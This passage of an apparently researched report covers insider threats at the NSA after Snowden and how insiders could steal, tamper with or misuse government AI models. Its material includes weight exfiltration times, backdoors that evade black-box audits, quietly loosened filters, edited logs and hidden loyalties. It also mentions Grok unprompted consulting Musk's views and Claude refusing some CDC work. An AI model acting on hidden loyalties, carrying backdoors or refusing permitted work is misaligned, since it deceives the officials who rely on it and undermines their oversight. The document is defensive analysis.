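| Monitor privileged users with technology | Not effective | Monitoring did not cover everyone with privileged access |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective | The number rose |
| Reduce the number of data transfer agents | Not effective | The number rose |

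Before the leaks, the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access. Officials had kept track on a manual spreadsheet, which they no longer had when the auditors asked for it. In the summer of 2013 the agency revoked some users' privileged access, arbitrarily by one official's account, and made them reapply. It then reported having fewer privileged users. The auditors objected that this had only established a starting count, and that the number of privileged users then rose steadily until May 2016, when the audit data ended.

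The same thing happened with data transfer agents. The old list had become corrupted in the months before the breach, so officials estimated how many agents there had been. In early 2014 they made everybody reapply, received fewer requests than their estimate, and called the difference a reduction. The number of approved agents then rose over the following year. An NSA technology official told the auditors that the exercise was meant to overhaul how the agency vetted these people, not to cut their number.

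The government blacked out all the counts, so outsiders cannot tell how large the increases were. The audit also does not directly show whether Alexander achieved his 90 percent cut, because he spoke of system administrators and the auditors counted everyone with privileged access. The rise they found would be hard to reconcile with a cut of that size unless administrators were a small part of the group.

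### The NSA's defense

The NSA agreed with all the recommendations but disputed the audit's tone. In its written reply, it called its progress "a good news story" and stressed that it had kept its intelligence work going throughout. It argued that no plan could eliminate insider risk, and the auditors accepted this point.

The auditors wrote that a senior technology official consistently described the NSA as more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks. The NSA asked them to reword the sentence and suggested "tactical" or "reactionary". The auditors agreed that those words were fair but did not change the sentence. The NSA did not assess the risks to its network until April 2016, nearly three years after it started fixing them.

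The Defense Department inspector general concluded that the NSA had reported some initiatives as complete when it had made only partial progress. The agency had good reason to act before it planned, since it had just lost an unknown number of secrets, but this left managers without an agreed definition of a finished initiative.

At least one serious breach of the rules occurred while the campaign was running. Nghia Pho, a developer employed by the NSA, took classified material home from 2010 until March 2015, well over a year after Secure the Net began. He later pleaded guilty and received five and a half years in prison.

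### The same three findings, again and again

The NSA's inspector general issued a classified audit of server security in June 2015. In 2018 the office published its first unclassified report to Congress, from which Nextgov highlighted the agency's failure to properly implement two-person access in data centers and equipment rooms. In September 2020 the office still listed this as a significant outstanding finding, along with system security plans that were often inaccurate or incomplete and improper scanning of removable media for viruses. ClearanceJobs' *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (February 2022) repeated all three findings and added that the agency had not yet acted on earlier recommendations about policing removable media.

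None of the three findings quite matches what Snowden did. A virus scan catches harmful software coming in, but he was taking files out. The two-person finding covers who may enter a server room. That rule matters because someone at a machine can remove a disk or plug in a device, but an administrator who works from a desk never enters the room. The published findings don't show whether anyone at the NSA now has to approve an administrator's commands, or how often a second person oversees a transfer to removable media.

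A system security plan describes who can reach a system and how, so reviewers who rely on an inaccurate one will approve arrangements that don't exist and miss others that do. Microsoft described its escorts in such a plan without mentioning China.

"Often" is also vague. The inspector general's staff had inspected 57 field sites over six years, according to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *NSA OIG Releases Unclassified Semiannual Report to Congress*, but the unclassified findings don't give a failure rate. A finding stays on the list until the office formally closes it, so this one's reappearance in 2020 and 2022 doesn't mean that every site was still failing.

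### Some improvement, and a log that stopped

Federal agencies' information security is graded each year on a five-level scale. At Level 2 an agency has defined its policies, at Level 3 it follows them consistently, and at Level 4 it also measures whether they work. In fiscal 2020 the NSA reached Level 3 in only one of eight areas. A year later it reached Level 3 in six, including identity and access management and continuous security monitoring, but Level 4 in none, according to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022). The office attributed the improvement to more attention from the agency's leaders.

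The same report describes a failure that its grades did not reflect. NSA systems that hold certain kinds of data must send their audit records to a central system, where the records are harder to tamper with. The inspector general found 11 systems that appeared to have sent nothing for three months in 2021. One of them, which held data collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, had failed to send its records for about 18 months. For roughly six of those months nobody had kept a local copy either, so those records are gone.

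Nobody has alleged that an insider caused or exploited the gap in the logs, but it would have greatly helped an insider who wanted to hide. Sending logs to a second machine protects them only if somebody notices when they stop arriving.

Other checks in this period had mixed results. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for April to September 2021 found that the agency did not effectively manage who could open certain restricted intelligence reports, so people with no need to see them might have been able to open them. Snowden had read a restricted report because somebody stored a draft in the wrong place. Eight years after his leaks, the NSA still had trouble enforcing access lists, though for a different reason.

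Less information is public after that. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) lists 228 open recommendations, some dating from March 2011, but identifies them only by number, so the list doesn't show whether the NSA ever fixed its two-person control. The oldest recommendations probably concern a 2011 finding that NSA offices and contractors could buy computer equipment without the required approvals, which the office still described as unresolved for hardware in 2020. The report also summarizes an audit of the NSA's use of AI, in which the inspector general called governance "still evolving" and recommended stronger oversight. The summary doesn't cover who administers the models.

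### What cleared companies must do

The NSA's audits cover one agency's networks, but companies with classified contracts must also run insider threat programs. President Obama ordered agencies to set up such programs in 2011, in response to Army analyst Chelsea Manning's leak of a large collection of files to WikiLeaks. The Pentagon did not extend the requirement to contractors until May 2016, nearly three years after Snowden's disclosures, and gave them until that November to comply. The requirement is now part of the federal regulation on industrial security.

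Under that regulation, a company must appoint a senior official with a clearance to run its insider threat program. It must collect and report information that suggests an employee may be a threat, train cleared staff before they get access and every year afterwards, and inspect itself annually. It must also monitor what users do on its classified computer systems.

The monitoring duty covers only the company's own network. Booz Allen made this point about Littlejohn, who ran his searches on IRS computers that the company could not monitor. The company may know that an employee is angry, in debt or about to be dismissed, while the agency may know that he has been running odd searches at night. A program works as intended only if somebody combines what they know. The duty also covers only classified systems, so it would not have applied to the Pentagon cloud systems that Microsoft's escorts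 worked on.

Outside checks on these companies have been patchy. GAO reported in 2018 that the responsible Pentagon agency, now called DCSA, could not review security at about 60 percent of cleared facilities in fiscal 2016, the year the insider threat rule took effect. GAO's 2026 audit reports 815 security violations for fiscal 2025, or about one for every fifteen cleared facilities. Companies report many of their own violations, and those with weak programs will find fewer to report, so the low rate might reflect either good security or poor detection.

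### What the case collections count

Researchers at CERT, a cybersecurity center at Carnegie Mellon University, have collected insider cases for more than two decades and had more than 3,000 by 2022, mostly from court records and news reports. One of their most detailed studies, published with the US Secret Service in 2005, examined 49 cases of computer sabotage in critical industries between 1996 and 2002. The researchers found the cases in Secret Service files and public reporting, studied the records, and interviewed some of the people involved.

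Of the 49 saboteurs, about 77 percent were current or former full-time employees of the organization they attacked. Another 8 percent were contractors or consultants and one was a subcontractor, or about five people in all. Of the whole group, 86 percent had technical jobs, and 90 percent had received administrator or other privileged access when they were hired. At the time of the attack, 59 percent no longer worked there, much like the Akhters and Boden.

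The study is old and covers mainly private industry before companies moved their computing to the cloud. It also selected for sabotage by computer, so it overrepresents people with the skills to commit it. Even so, it gives little support to the idea that contractors commit most of these crimes.

The Pentagon's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center keeps a different collection. In 2017 one of its researchers, Katherine Herbig, published an analysis of 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses between 1947 and 2015. She worked from published sources and included leakers and people who broke export laws as well as classic spies. Her list includes soldiers, civil servants, contractors and people with no government job. It averages about three people a year, in a country where millions hold clearances, but it omits spies who were never caught and those whom the government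 dealt with quietly.

Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* combines cases from Verizon's own investigators with others from police forces, security companies and public disclosures. In the 2024 edition, insiders were involved in 35 percent of more than 10,000 confirmed breaches. Nearly three-quarters of those were mistakes, such as emailing a file to the wrong person. In the 2025 edition, the share of breaches that involved a third party doubled to 30 percent. That figure does not measure breaches by contractors alone, because it includes cases in which outside hackers exploited flaws in a supplier's software.

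Verizon counts an individual contractor who works inside an organization as an insider, but a company that provides outsourced computer support as a partner. By those definitions, Snowden would be an insider and the Akhters, from the agencies' point of view, would be partners. Neither total therefore measures the share of breaches caused by contractors.

Official investigation counts have a similar weakness. The NSA's inspector general confirmed eight cases of contractors overbilling for labor between April and September 2021. The office neither opened nor completed any investigations into disclosures of classified information during those six months, or between October 2024 and March 2025. This doesn't show that NSA contractors never leak, because other offices, including the FBI, also investigate leaks, and inspectors general spend much of their time on financial matters.

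### Why a count says nothing about risk

Comparing the risk from contractors and employees requires knowing how many of each had access, as well as how many cases each group caused. Suppose an agency has had ten insider cases in ten years, six by contractors and four by its own employees. If 3,000 contractors and 1,000 employees had access, there were 2 cases per thousand contractors and 4 per thousand employees, so the average contractor was half as risky as the average employee. If 1,000 contractors and 3,000 employees had access, the rates were 6 and about 1.3 per thousand, so the average contractor was more than four times as risky.

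Whether contractors look over-represented among insider cases can depend on the denominator. In ODNI's tables for 2019, contractors were about 24 percent of the people eligible for classified information and 32 percent of those who had access to it. If contractors accounted for 30 percent of cases, they would look over-represented by the first measure and slightly under-represented by the second. Access is the better measure here, since an eligible person who has never been given access can't abuse it.

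Another problem is that most lists of famous leakers contain only about ten cases. If contractors were 32 percent of those with access and were as likely as everyone else to become insider threats, a list of ten would still include five or more contractors nearly one time in five by chance.

A rate for administrators can't be calculated because the published clearance figures don't count them separately. A proper rate would also have to account for how long each person had access, how much access they had, and how likely their organization was to catch them.

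### Whether contractors are riskier than employees

The case against contractors is based on how they are managed. A contractor answers to both a company and a government agency, and each may assume the other is paying attention. Companies profit from filling posts quickly, which may have helped the Akhters get through a background check covering seven years. When a contractor loses his job, both the company and the agency have to cut off his access. Contractors may also change employers so often, as Martin did, that no manager knows them well.

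Some factors reduce the risk from contractors. A company can usually dismiss a worker faster than an agency can, and it risks losing its contracts if he steals. Booz Allen lost all of its Treasury work over Littlejohn. Cleared contractors also go through the same government vetting as civil servants, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to be less trustworthy.

The best counterexample is Jack Teixeira, because his job closely resembled Snowden's. As an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, he maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit. He had one employer and a military chain of command. From 2022 he posted classified material in chat groups on Discord, and the FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 15 years in prison. His supervisors had caught him taking notes on classified material and told him to stop, but the Air Force's inspector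 general found that people in the unit who knew about his behavior failed to report it properly. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

Joshua Schulte was a CIA employee who wrote hacking software. After managers took away some of his administrator rights in 2016, he used the access he still had to restore them, copied the agency's tools from a backup and deleted logs. WikiLeaks published the tools, and a jury convicted him in 2022. His managers had taken roughly the step that Opexus failed to take with Muneeb Akhter, but they left him enough access to undo it.

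Teixeira, Schulte, Pho and Manning all worked directly for the government, while Snowden, Martin and Littlejohn were contractors. These cases are too few to show which group is riskier. The employee cases do weaken the argument that contractors are riskier because their supervision is divided, since a unit with a single chain of command missed much the same warning signs. Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira all had technical jobs with broad access, and an agency that tried to manage insider risk mainly by replacing contractors with its own staff would leave that access in place.

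## What an administrator could do to a government AI model

An AI model gives contractors and government staff with broad access something new to copy, alter or operate. Most research on this risk consists of threat analyses, which examine how an attacker could reach a system and what they would gain, but not how often anyone would try. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, reports that as of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights.

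### Who could do what

The access an insider would need depends on his job and his goal. The entries in this table are inferences from the usual division of work, not findings about any particular agency.

| Role | Copy | Alter | Operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center technician | The disks that hold the weights, plus the keys that decrypt them, which the job does not normally include | Administrator rights on the machines; with physical access alone he can break the service but hardly steer it | An account on the service, or administrator rights on a machine that runs it |
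| Cloud operator | Rights to read the stored weights and use their keys, or control of a machine while the model runs on it | Rights to replace the stored weights or the software that loads them | Spare chips, and the right to start the model on them |
| Model company's engineer | Direct access to the weights, where the company allows it | A role in training, or the right to release a new version | Access to internal versions, which may lack the public filters |
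| Integrator's engineer | Usually no weights, but often the system prompt, the agency's documents and the logs of officials' questions | Rights to edit the system prompt, the filters or the document search | A test account, or the right to create accounts |
| Escort | Whatever the session can reach, on his own initiative or an engineer's instructions | The same rights, or a harmful command he doesn't recognize | The same rights, for as long as the session lasts |

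Usually, only a cloud operator or someone at the model company could steal the weights, but an integrator's engineer could mislead a whole agency with access rights he uses every week. An escort could unknowingly do harm if he understands the commands as poorly as a current Microsoft escort said the team did.

### How much there is to copy

A model's weights fit on a few disks because the finished file contains only a fixed set of numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Producing that file can be expensive. RAND (2024), a US research organization, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

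A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Prosecutors estimated that Harold Martin had taken home fifty times that much data. Copying the model over a link that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes about two and a quarter hours. At ten gigabits per second, it takes about 13 minutes. Storing each weight in half a byte halves these times but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

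RAND assumed that the size of leading models makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. That is true where normal traffic is light. If a thousand officials receive replies at once, each at 200 characters a second, the service sends out about 200,000 bytes per second. Copying out a terabyte at that rate would take 58 days, so capping outgoing traffic slightly above it would make theft by that route very slow. RAND included hardware-enforced limits of this kind in its fourth security level. Some of RAND's experts called them incredibly useful, while others called them ineffective and bound to obstruct legitimate work.

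A cap on replies limits only the data that leaves through replies. Administrators also load new versions, make backups and move models off faulty machines, and each of these jobs can involve terabytes of data. Snowden's copying went unnoticed partly because his job included moving large numbers of files. A cloud operator who copied a model during a scheduled migration could go unnoticed for the same reason.

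### What the thief would still need

A thief who takes encrypted weights also needs the keys. To run the model, he needs chips with enough fast memory to hold the weights. One server with eight high-end AI chips can hold about a terabyte and costs several hundred thousand dollars, though he could rent one. He must also know the model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations that use the weights. RAND considered architecture harder to protect than weights, since many engineers need to know it and a thief might infer it from the weights.

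Once the model is stolen, running it is cheap: RAND estimated in 2024 that it costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The stolen copy runs without the owner's filters and logs, so the owner cannot block or see the thief's requests.

Whether stealing a model's weights is worth the risk depends on what the administrator could get legally. Developers publish the weights of many capable models for anyone to download, so a thief gains only what the stolen model does better than the best free one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that closed models are more capable on average. A foreign intelligence service would have another reason to want the exact model an agency uses. With its own copy, it could search in private for questions that mislead the model and then use them against the live service.

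### RAND's analysis and what followed

Most of this thinking starts with RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which Sella Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. They generally included a method if it had worked against a real computer system, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases.

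Some attackers get in through suppliers. RAND's examples include the break-in at the Office of Personnel Management, which stored security clearance application forms. Hackers based in China used a credential stolen from a subcontractor, and the breach affected tens of millions of those records. A company that maintains an agency's AI service could expose it in the same way, even if all the company's employees were honest.

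RAND also proposed five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the level below it. Level 2 is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks at that level. Level 3 is meant to stop most insiders, and it covers disgruntled employees and industrial spies. A company at Level 3 keeps its weights in a few controlled places, lets staff use them only through software that hinders copying, and requires more than one person to approve sensitive access. Stopping an administrator who works for a major intelligence agency would require Level 4 or 5, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve Level 5.

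RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. Some insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The experts overwhelmingly favored confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a machine works on it and would limit what a cloud operator could read from memory. In mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use with these models.

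This agreement is a good reason to take insiders seriously, but it doesn't measure the threat they pose. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 staff at leading AI companies and only two specialists in insider threats. The feasibility scores are also based on a typical technology company with basic defenses, so they are weak evidence about a classified government cloud.

RAND counted at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two. The later finding that there were no confirmed thefts uses a different definition. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA online after the company had shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. The Mistral leak is the closer parallel to contractor abuse, because a person outside the developer had authorized access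 to the weights and passed them on.

RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the list of things to protect to include the methods that make models better, which an employee can give away in a short conversation. An agency's administrators seldom know those methods, so the risk comes mainly from the model company's staff. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) includes a proposal to use government clearance checks, or parts of them, for AI researchers in sensitive jobs. Nearly everyone who applies passes those checks, as Snowden and Martin both did.

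*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes a more speculative scenario. The head of security at an AI company, known for his strictness, grows attached to a model that his employer plans to retire, and he copies its weights to his own server through a weakness he introduced. None of the convicted contractors had a motive like this. The more plausible part is that the person who designs the alarms can avoid them, as Peter Williams's role in investigating his own leak also suggests.

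### Which developers promise protection from insiders

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some AI developers commit to protecting model weights from insiders and criminal groups, while others have made no public security commitments.

Anthropic's published history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) is detailed enough to compare with RAND's levels. In October 2024, the company described the controls it planned for more dangerous models, though it did not commit to them. Nobody would have permanent high-level access to the weights, and anyone who needed access would have to give a reason, get a colleague's approval and confirm the request on a hardware device. The company also planned to use fake weights as bait for intruders.

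In May 2025, shortly before applying its ASL-3 security standard to its most capable model, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude attacks by "sophisticated insiders" and insiders working for a state. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who had standing access to systems that process the model's weights or could request temporary access. That describes most people who administer a model. The controls might still stop such a person, but Anthropic no longer promised that they would. The standard's list of attackers also referred to "internal employees", which does not obviously include the staff of cloud companies whose machines run the model.

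Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.3 has been in force since May 26. Anthropic's published notes on the changes since the rewrite do not mention insiders, so they do not show whether the exclusion still applies.

OpenAI said in October 2023 that it was investing in safeguards against insiders and that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside the company and Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Because Microsoft also held the weights at the time, OpenAI's safeguards against its own staff could cover only part of the risk.

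### Changing the weights, the system prompt, the filters or the logs

RAND dealt only with theft. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) covers tampering, which it divides into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model perform worse, while subversion plants a behavior that serves the attacker, such as a backdoor that activates only when a particular trigger is present.

Banerjee and Aarne think the main danger is in training. An attacker who slips harmful examples into the training data leaves no obvious trace in the finished model, because the developer releases the altered version as the official one. People without inside access can try this too. Banerjee and Aarne cite a researcher who put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later used in training, which let users get round its model's safety rules.

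Administrators who get access to the model after its release have a harder task. The developer can compute a fingerprint of the official weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number. Comparing it with the fingerprint of the copy in use would reveal a swap. RAND's Level 3 recommendations include frequent checks of system configurations against a trusted baseline. A check on the weights works if somebody other than the administrator runs it and examines the copy that is answering questions.

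If nobody runs that check, users are unlikely to notice a careful change to the weights. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, describes an experiment in which auditors who could only question a model failed to find its planted goal, while those with its weights and training data succeeded. Lamerton and Roger (2026) reached a similar result with small models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. An insider who altered a developer's master copy could affect every customer, while one who altered the copy in a single agency's cloud would affect only that agency.

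A change to the **system prompt** affects everyone who uses that version of the assistant, and an insider can make one without knowing how to train a model. Officials can't normally see the prompt, but the integrator's other engineers can, and a record of past versions would show who edited it. In May 2025, xAI reported that somebody had changed the system prompt of its Grok chatbot without authorization. Users noticed within a day because Grok kept bringing up violence against white South Africans in unrelated conversations. An instruction to play down one supplier's faults would not have caused such odd replies.

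Loosening a **filter** is less likely to be noticed than tightening it. Officials complain if a filter starts blocking ordinary questions, but if it stops blocking forbidden ones, most never find out because they don't ask them. Testers who regularly resubmit a fixed set of banned requests would notice. An insider could also relax the filter for a single account, which those testers would miss unless they used that account.

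Editing the **logs** misleads anyone who investigates later, though it doesn't change the answers officials get. Usually the investigator doesn't know there is anything to investigate. RAND listed logs of sensitive interactions at Level 2 but hardware protection for them only at Level 4. An agency can get much of that protection sooner by keeping its own copy of the logs under staff who have nothing to do with the service.

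The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research program on hidden behavior in AI, describes two cases involving insiders at AI companies. In one, the Justice Department charged a Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets to start a company in China. In the other, an intern sabotaged model training by tampering with code, according to a Chinese news report relayed by Reuters. Little public information is available about the intern, but if the account is right, a junior employee had enough access to damage a model before release.

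### Using the model without permission

Using a model without authorization is easier than stealing it, because the owner has already installed the chips, software and keys needed to run it. A person who signs in as another user gets that user's access, which can include every document an AI assistant may search for them. Someone in Snowden's position, signed in with a co-worker's certificate, could simply ask the assistant for the interesting files.

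A cloud operator might instead start a second copy of the model that writes no logs. He would need unused chips, and a large model occupies at least one whole server, so the company's records of hardware use could expose him even if the service's logs showed nothing. An integrator's engineer with a test account needs no extra chips, but his questions pass through the normal service, which may record them.

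Prosecutors could list the questions the Akhter brothers allegedly asked an AI tool, and the minute of each, because a record survived. If the brothers had been able to run a model privately, that evidence would probably not exist.

AI companies face a similar problem with models they use only internally. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), these models can increase the damage a malicious insider can do and are valuable targets for theft. Sixteen companies agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to assess the risks of their models before and after releasing them. An employee with an unreleased, unfiltered model could have a stronger tool than any customer, including the government.

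### Hidden loyalties and exclusive use

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that insiders could use AI to seize a country. Seizing a country has always required the help of many people, such as soldiers and officials, and some of them refuse. If AI systems can do the work instead, a small group that controls the systems no longer needs anyone else's consent. An insider could give a model used across government a hidden loyalty, so that it appeared to serve everyone while advancing his interests. He could also keep the strongest model for himself or his faction, leaving rivals with weaker ones.

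The argument depends on AI becoming capable enough to replace large numbers of officials and soldiers, and on governments letting it do so. Without both, a disloyal assistant could bias briefings or leak information but could not take over a state. Banerjee and Aarne judged in 2026 that existing models lacked the awareness and independence to scheme on someone's behalf in a sophisticated way, but expected this could change soon. They considered simple backdoors already feasible.

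Critics within the field argue more about how hard the problem is than about whether it exists. Banerjee (2026) argued in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* that defenders have structural advantages. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, he called the problem "very tractable" but also described hidden loyalty as one of the most plausible paths to a coup with AI. His confidence is reasonable where the developer controls its training data, since Lamerton and Roger found that monitoring the data could identify harmful examples that testing the finished model missed. Monitoring helps less if the attacker runs the company, because he can decide who does it.

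*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, mentions a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions. The description fits xAI's Grok 4, which users found looking up Elon Musk's opinions in July 2025. xAI said the model had inferred on its own that it should match its maker's views. If so, nobody planted the loyalty, and auditors who find this kind of bias can't assume an insider put it there.

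The argument about hidden loyalties applies most strongly to contractor administrators at the model company. A hidden loyalty has to be introduced during training, which data-center technicians and most cloud operators never touch. An integrator could introduce one if it gives the model extra training on an agency's records. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are mainly concerned with leaders, such as company executives and heads of state, who could order engineers to introduce one.

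*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends buying AI from several vendors and getting the tools for testing it from someone else. Using several vendors makes it harder for one company's insider to influence a whole government. This protection shrinks if the models all run on one cloud or one integrator writes all their system prompts, because the same administrator could then reach every model.

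Someone could gain exclusive use of a model without tampering with it, by controlling which people receive accounts and which version they get. The rules on this are unsettled enough that the Pentagon and Anthropic have gone to court over limits on the military's use of Anthropic's models. To reduce the risk of theft, RAND recommends cutting access to the low tens of people, but that would also leave fewer people who would know if a small group were misusing the model. Requiring approvals from people in different organizations, such as the agency and the developer, would reduce both risks better than a short list drawn up by one boss.

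### Where the comparison with stolen documents breaks down

Stealing a model is in some respects like stealing a document. The owner may not notice for years, nobody can get the copy back, and an administrator's ordinary work gives him a reason to be on the systems that store the files.

The comparison is weaker after the theft, because a thief can read a document anywhere but needs expensive chips to use weights. A single page from Snowden's collection could make a newspaper story, but half of a model is usually useless, so a thief interrupted midway may leave with little. Weights are also easier to guard. The NSA had to protect millions of documents that thousands of people needed to open, while a developer can keep its weights in a handful of places and let nearly everyone use the model without access to them.

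A stolen model loses much of its advantage when a better one appears, often within a year, whereas a stolen list of foreign informants can endanger people for decades. But the theft of a model could take longer to discover. The Snowden and Littlejohn cases came to light through news stories, and a foreign service that runs a stolen model in its own data center has no reason to publish anything.

Document theft also gives little guidance about tampering, because a model that has been tampered with keeps answering questions. Vitek Boden's interference with the sewage alarms is a better comparison, although sewage spills exposed it and tampering with a model might be harder to notice.

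If an administrator stole the weights of a commercial model that an agency uses, the theft would mainly hurt the company that made the model. The agency's own secrets are more likely to be in the documents its assistant can search and in the logs of what officials asked. An integrator's engineer who copied those logs could see which countries, companies and people the government was asking about, without needing any chips or knowledge of AI.

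## Who can reach deployed government AI: contracts, sworn statements and court rulings

Outsiders usually have to guess who can access an AI model on a classified network, because the contracts are secret and the companies describe their systems only in general terms. A 2026 lawsuit made one such arrangement much clearer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sued the Pentagon for declaring it a risk to national security. Two of its executives gave sworn statements about what the company could do to a model the military was already using, and the government's lawyers had to respond.

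Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out both sides' evidence in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling for Anthropic.

### How the dispute began

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, on the platforms of Anthropic's partner companies. The usage policy for these customers allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

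At first these limits caused no trouble. DCSA gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the government authorized Claude for data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, the levels at which Microsoft's escorts worked. A month later the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic.

That fall, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

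On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation the same day and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon issued formal designations under two laws. Anthropic challenged one before Lin and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so two courts ruled on much the same facts.

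### The Pentagon's fear of an off switch

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the Pentagon's technical case in a four-page memo dated March 2. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company felt the military had crossed one of its red lines. He also worried that the model could "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

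These fears make some sense for public chatbots, because the developer normally controls the running service, can watch for abuse as it happens and can replace the model overnight. A company with that much access to a military network would have more control than Microsoft's engineers in China, who needed an escort to enter their commands.

Michael did not explain how Anthropic would reach a model inside the Pentagon's systems. Lin found nothing in the government's files that described the technical means, even in general terms.

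### What Anthropic's executives swore

Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, who gave most of the detail about military systems. Ramasamy said Anthropic's only role in deployment is to provide the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, the company that holds the main government contract. Once the model is in use, he said, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down.

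Ramasamy described a deployed Claude model as static, meaning that it cannot change or degrade on its own. Its weights stay the same however many questions officials ask. Anthropic cannot patch the model like ordinary software, so changing it requires training a new model to replace it.

The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before it goes into use. Testers give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. The Pentagon then decides whether to approve the model.

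The public version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts.

The two disputed restrictions therefore existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see whether the military followed them. Nor would it be able to see an official or contractor using Claude without authorization. Anyone trying to catch that person would depend on logs kept by the government and its other contractors.

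### How much the statements prove

Anthropic had a strong financial interest in these claims because it expected the designation and the wider ban to cost it at least half of its defense-related revenue and to cut its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. It repeated the claims to the D.C. Circuit in a 96-page filing in April (AP, 2026).

The government was well placed to contradict Anthropic, because the Pentagon controls its own networks and had begun an audit to look for malicious or unintended changes in the Anthropic technology it was using. But it offered no evidence that the company could reach a deployed model, and it didn't claim that the audit had found anything. Its lawyers relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in one of their own arguments. The government had access to the systems and a strong reason to find a mistake in Anthropic's account, so its failure to produce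 one is much better support than the company's word alone.

Nobody cross-examined Ramasamy at a trial, because Lin decided the case by summary judgment, which courts use when the parties have no genuine dispute about the important facts. She accepted his account because the government had not rebutted it, and she cited no independent inspection of the networks. The public cannot check how a classified system works.

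His account also concerns what Anthropic can do as a company. A dishonest employee might still persuade someone at the prime contractor to help, much as Snowden persuaded a colleague to lend him a certificate.

### What each side conceded

By the August ruling, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could disrupt a deployed model, which was the main danger in Michael's memo. Lin took this as a concession that the risk was "entirely unfounded". The government also conceded that Claude itself is no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose workings people cannot fully inspect.

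The government still worried about the next version. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" change a model's behavior before delivering it, to suit the company's moral and policy judgments. Ramasamy's account does not rule this out. Anthropic trains every version of Claude Gov and decides what goes into the training. The company answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides whether to install it.

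The government offered no evidence that the tests would miss a hidden function, though it could have found some. Testers whose prompts resemble ordinary work could easily miss a backdoor, much as auditors who could only question the model missed its planted goal in the Foundation for American Innovation's example. Anthropic's reassurance about new versions is therefore weaker than its reassurance about deployed ones, but the same weakness applies to any other developer whose models the Pentagon tests this way.

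The case also showed that a model can fail its users even when nobody has tampered with it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and partner companies to make the model usable for the CDC's work, and Lin found no sign that the CDC thought anyone had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently. However, an agency that depends on a model also depends on choices the developer made in advance, and may learn of them only when an urgent request fails.

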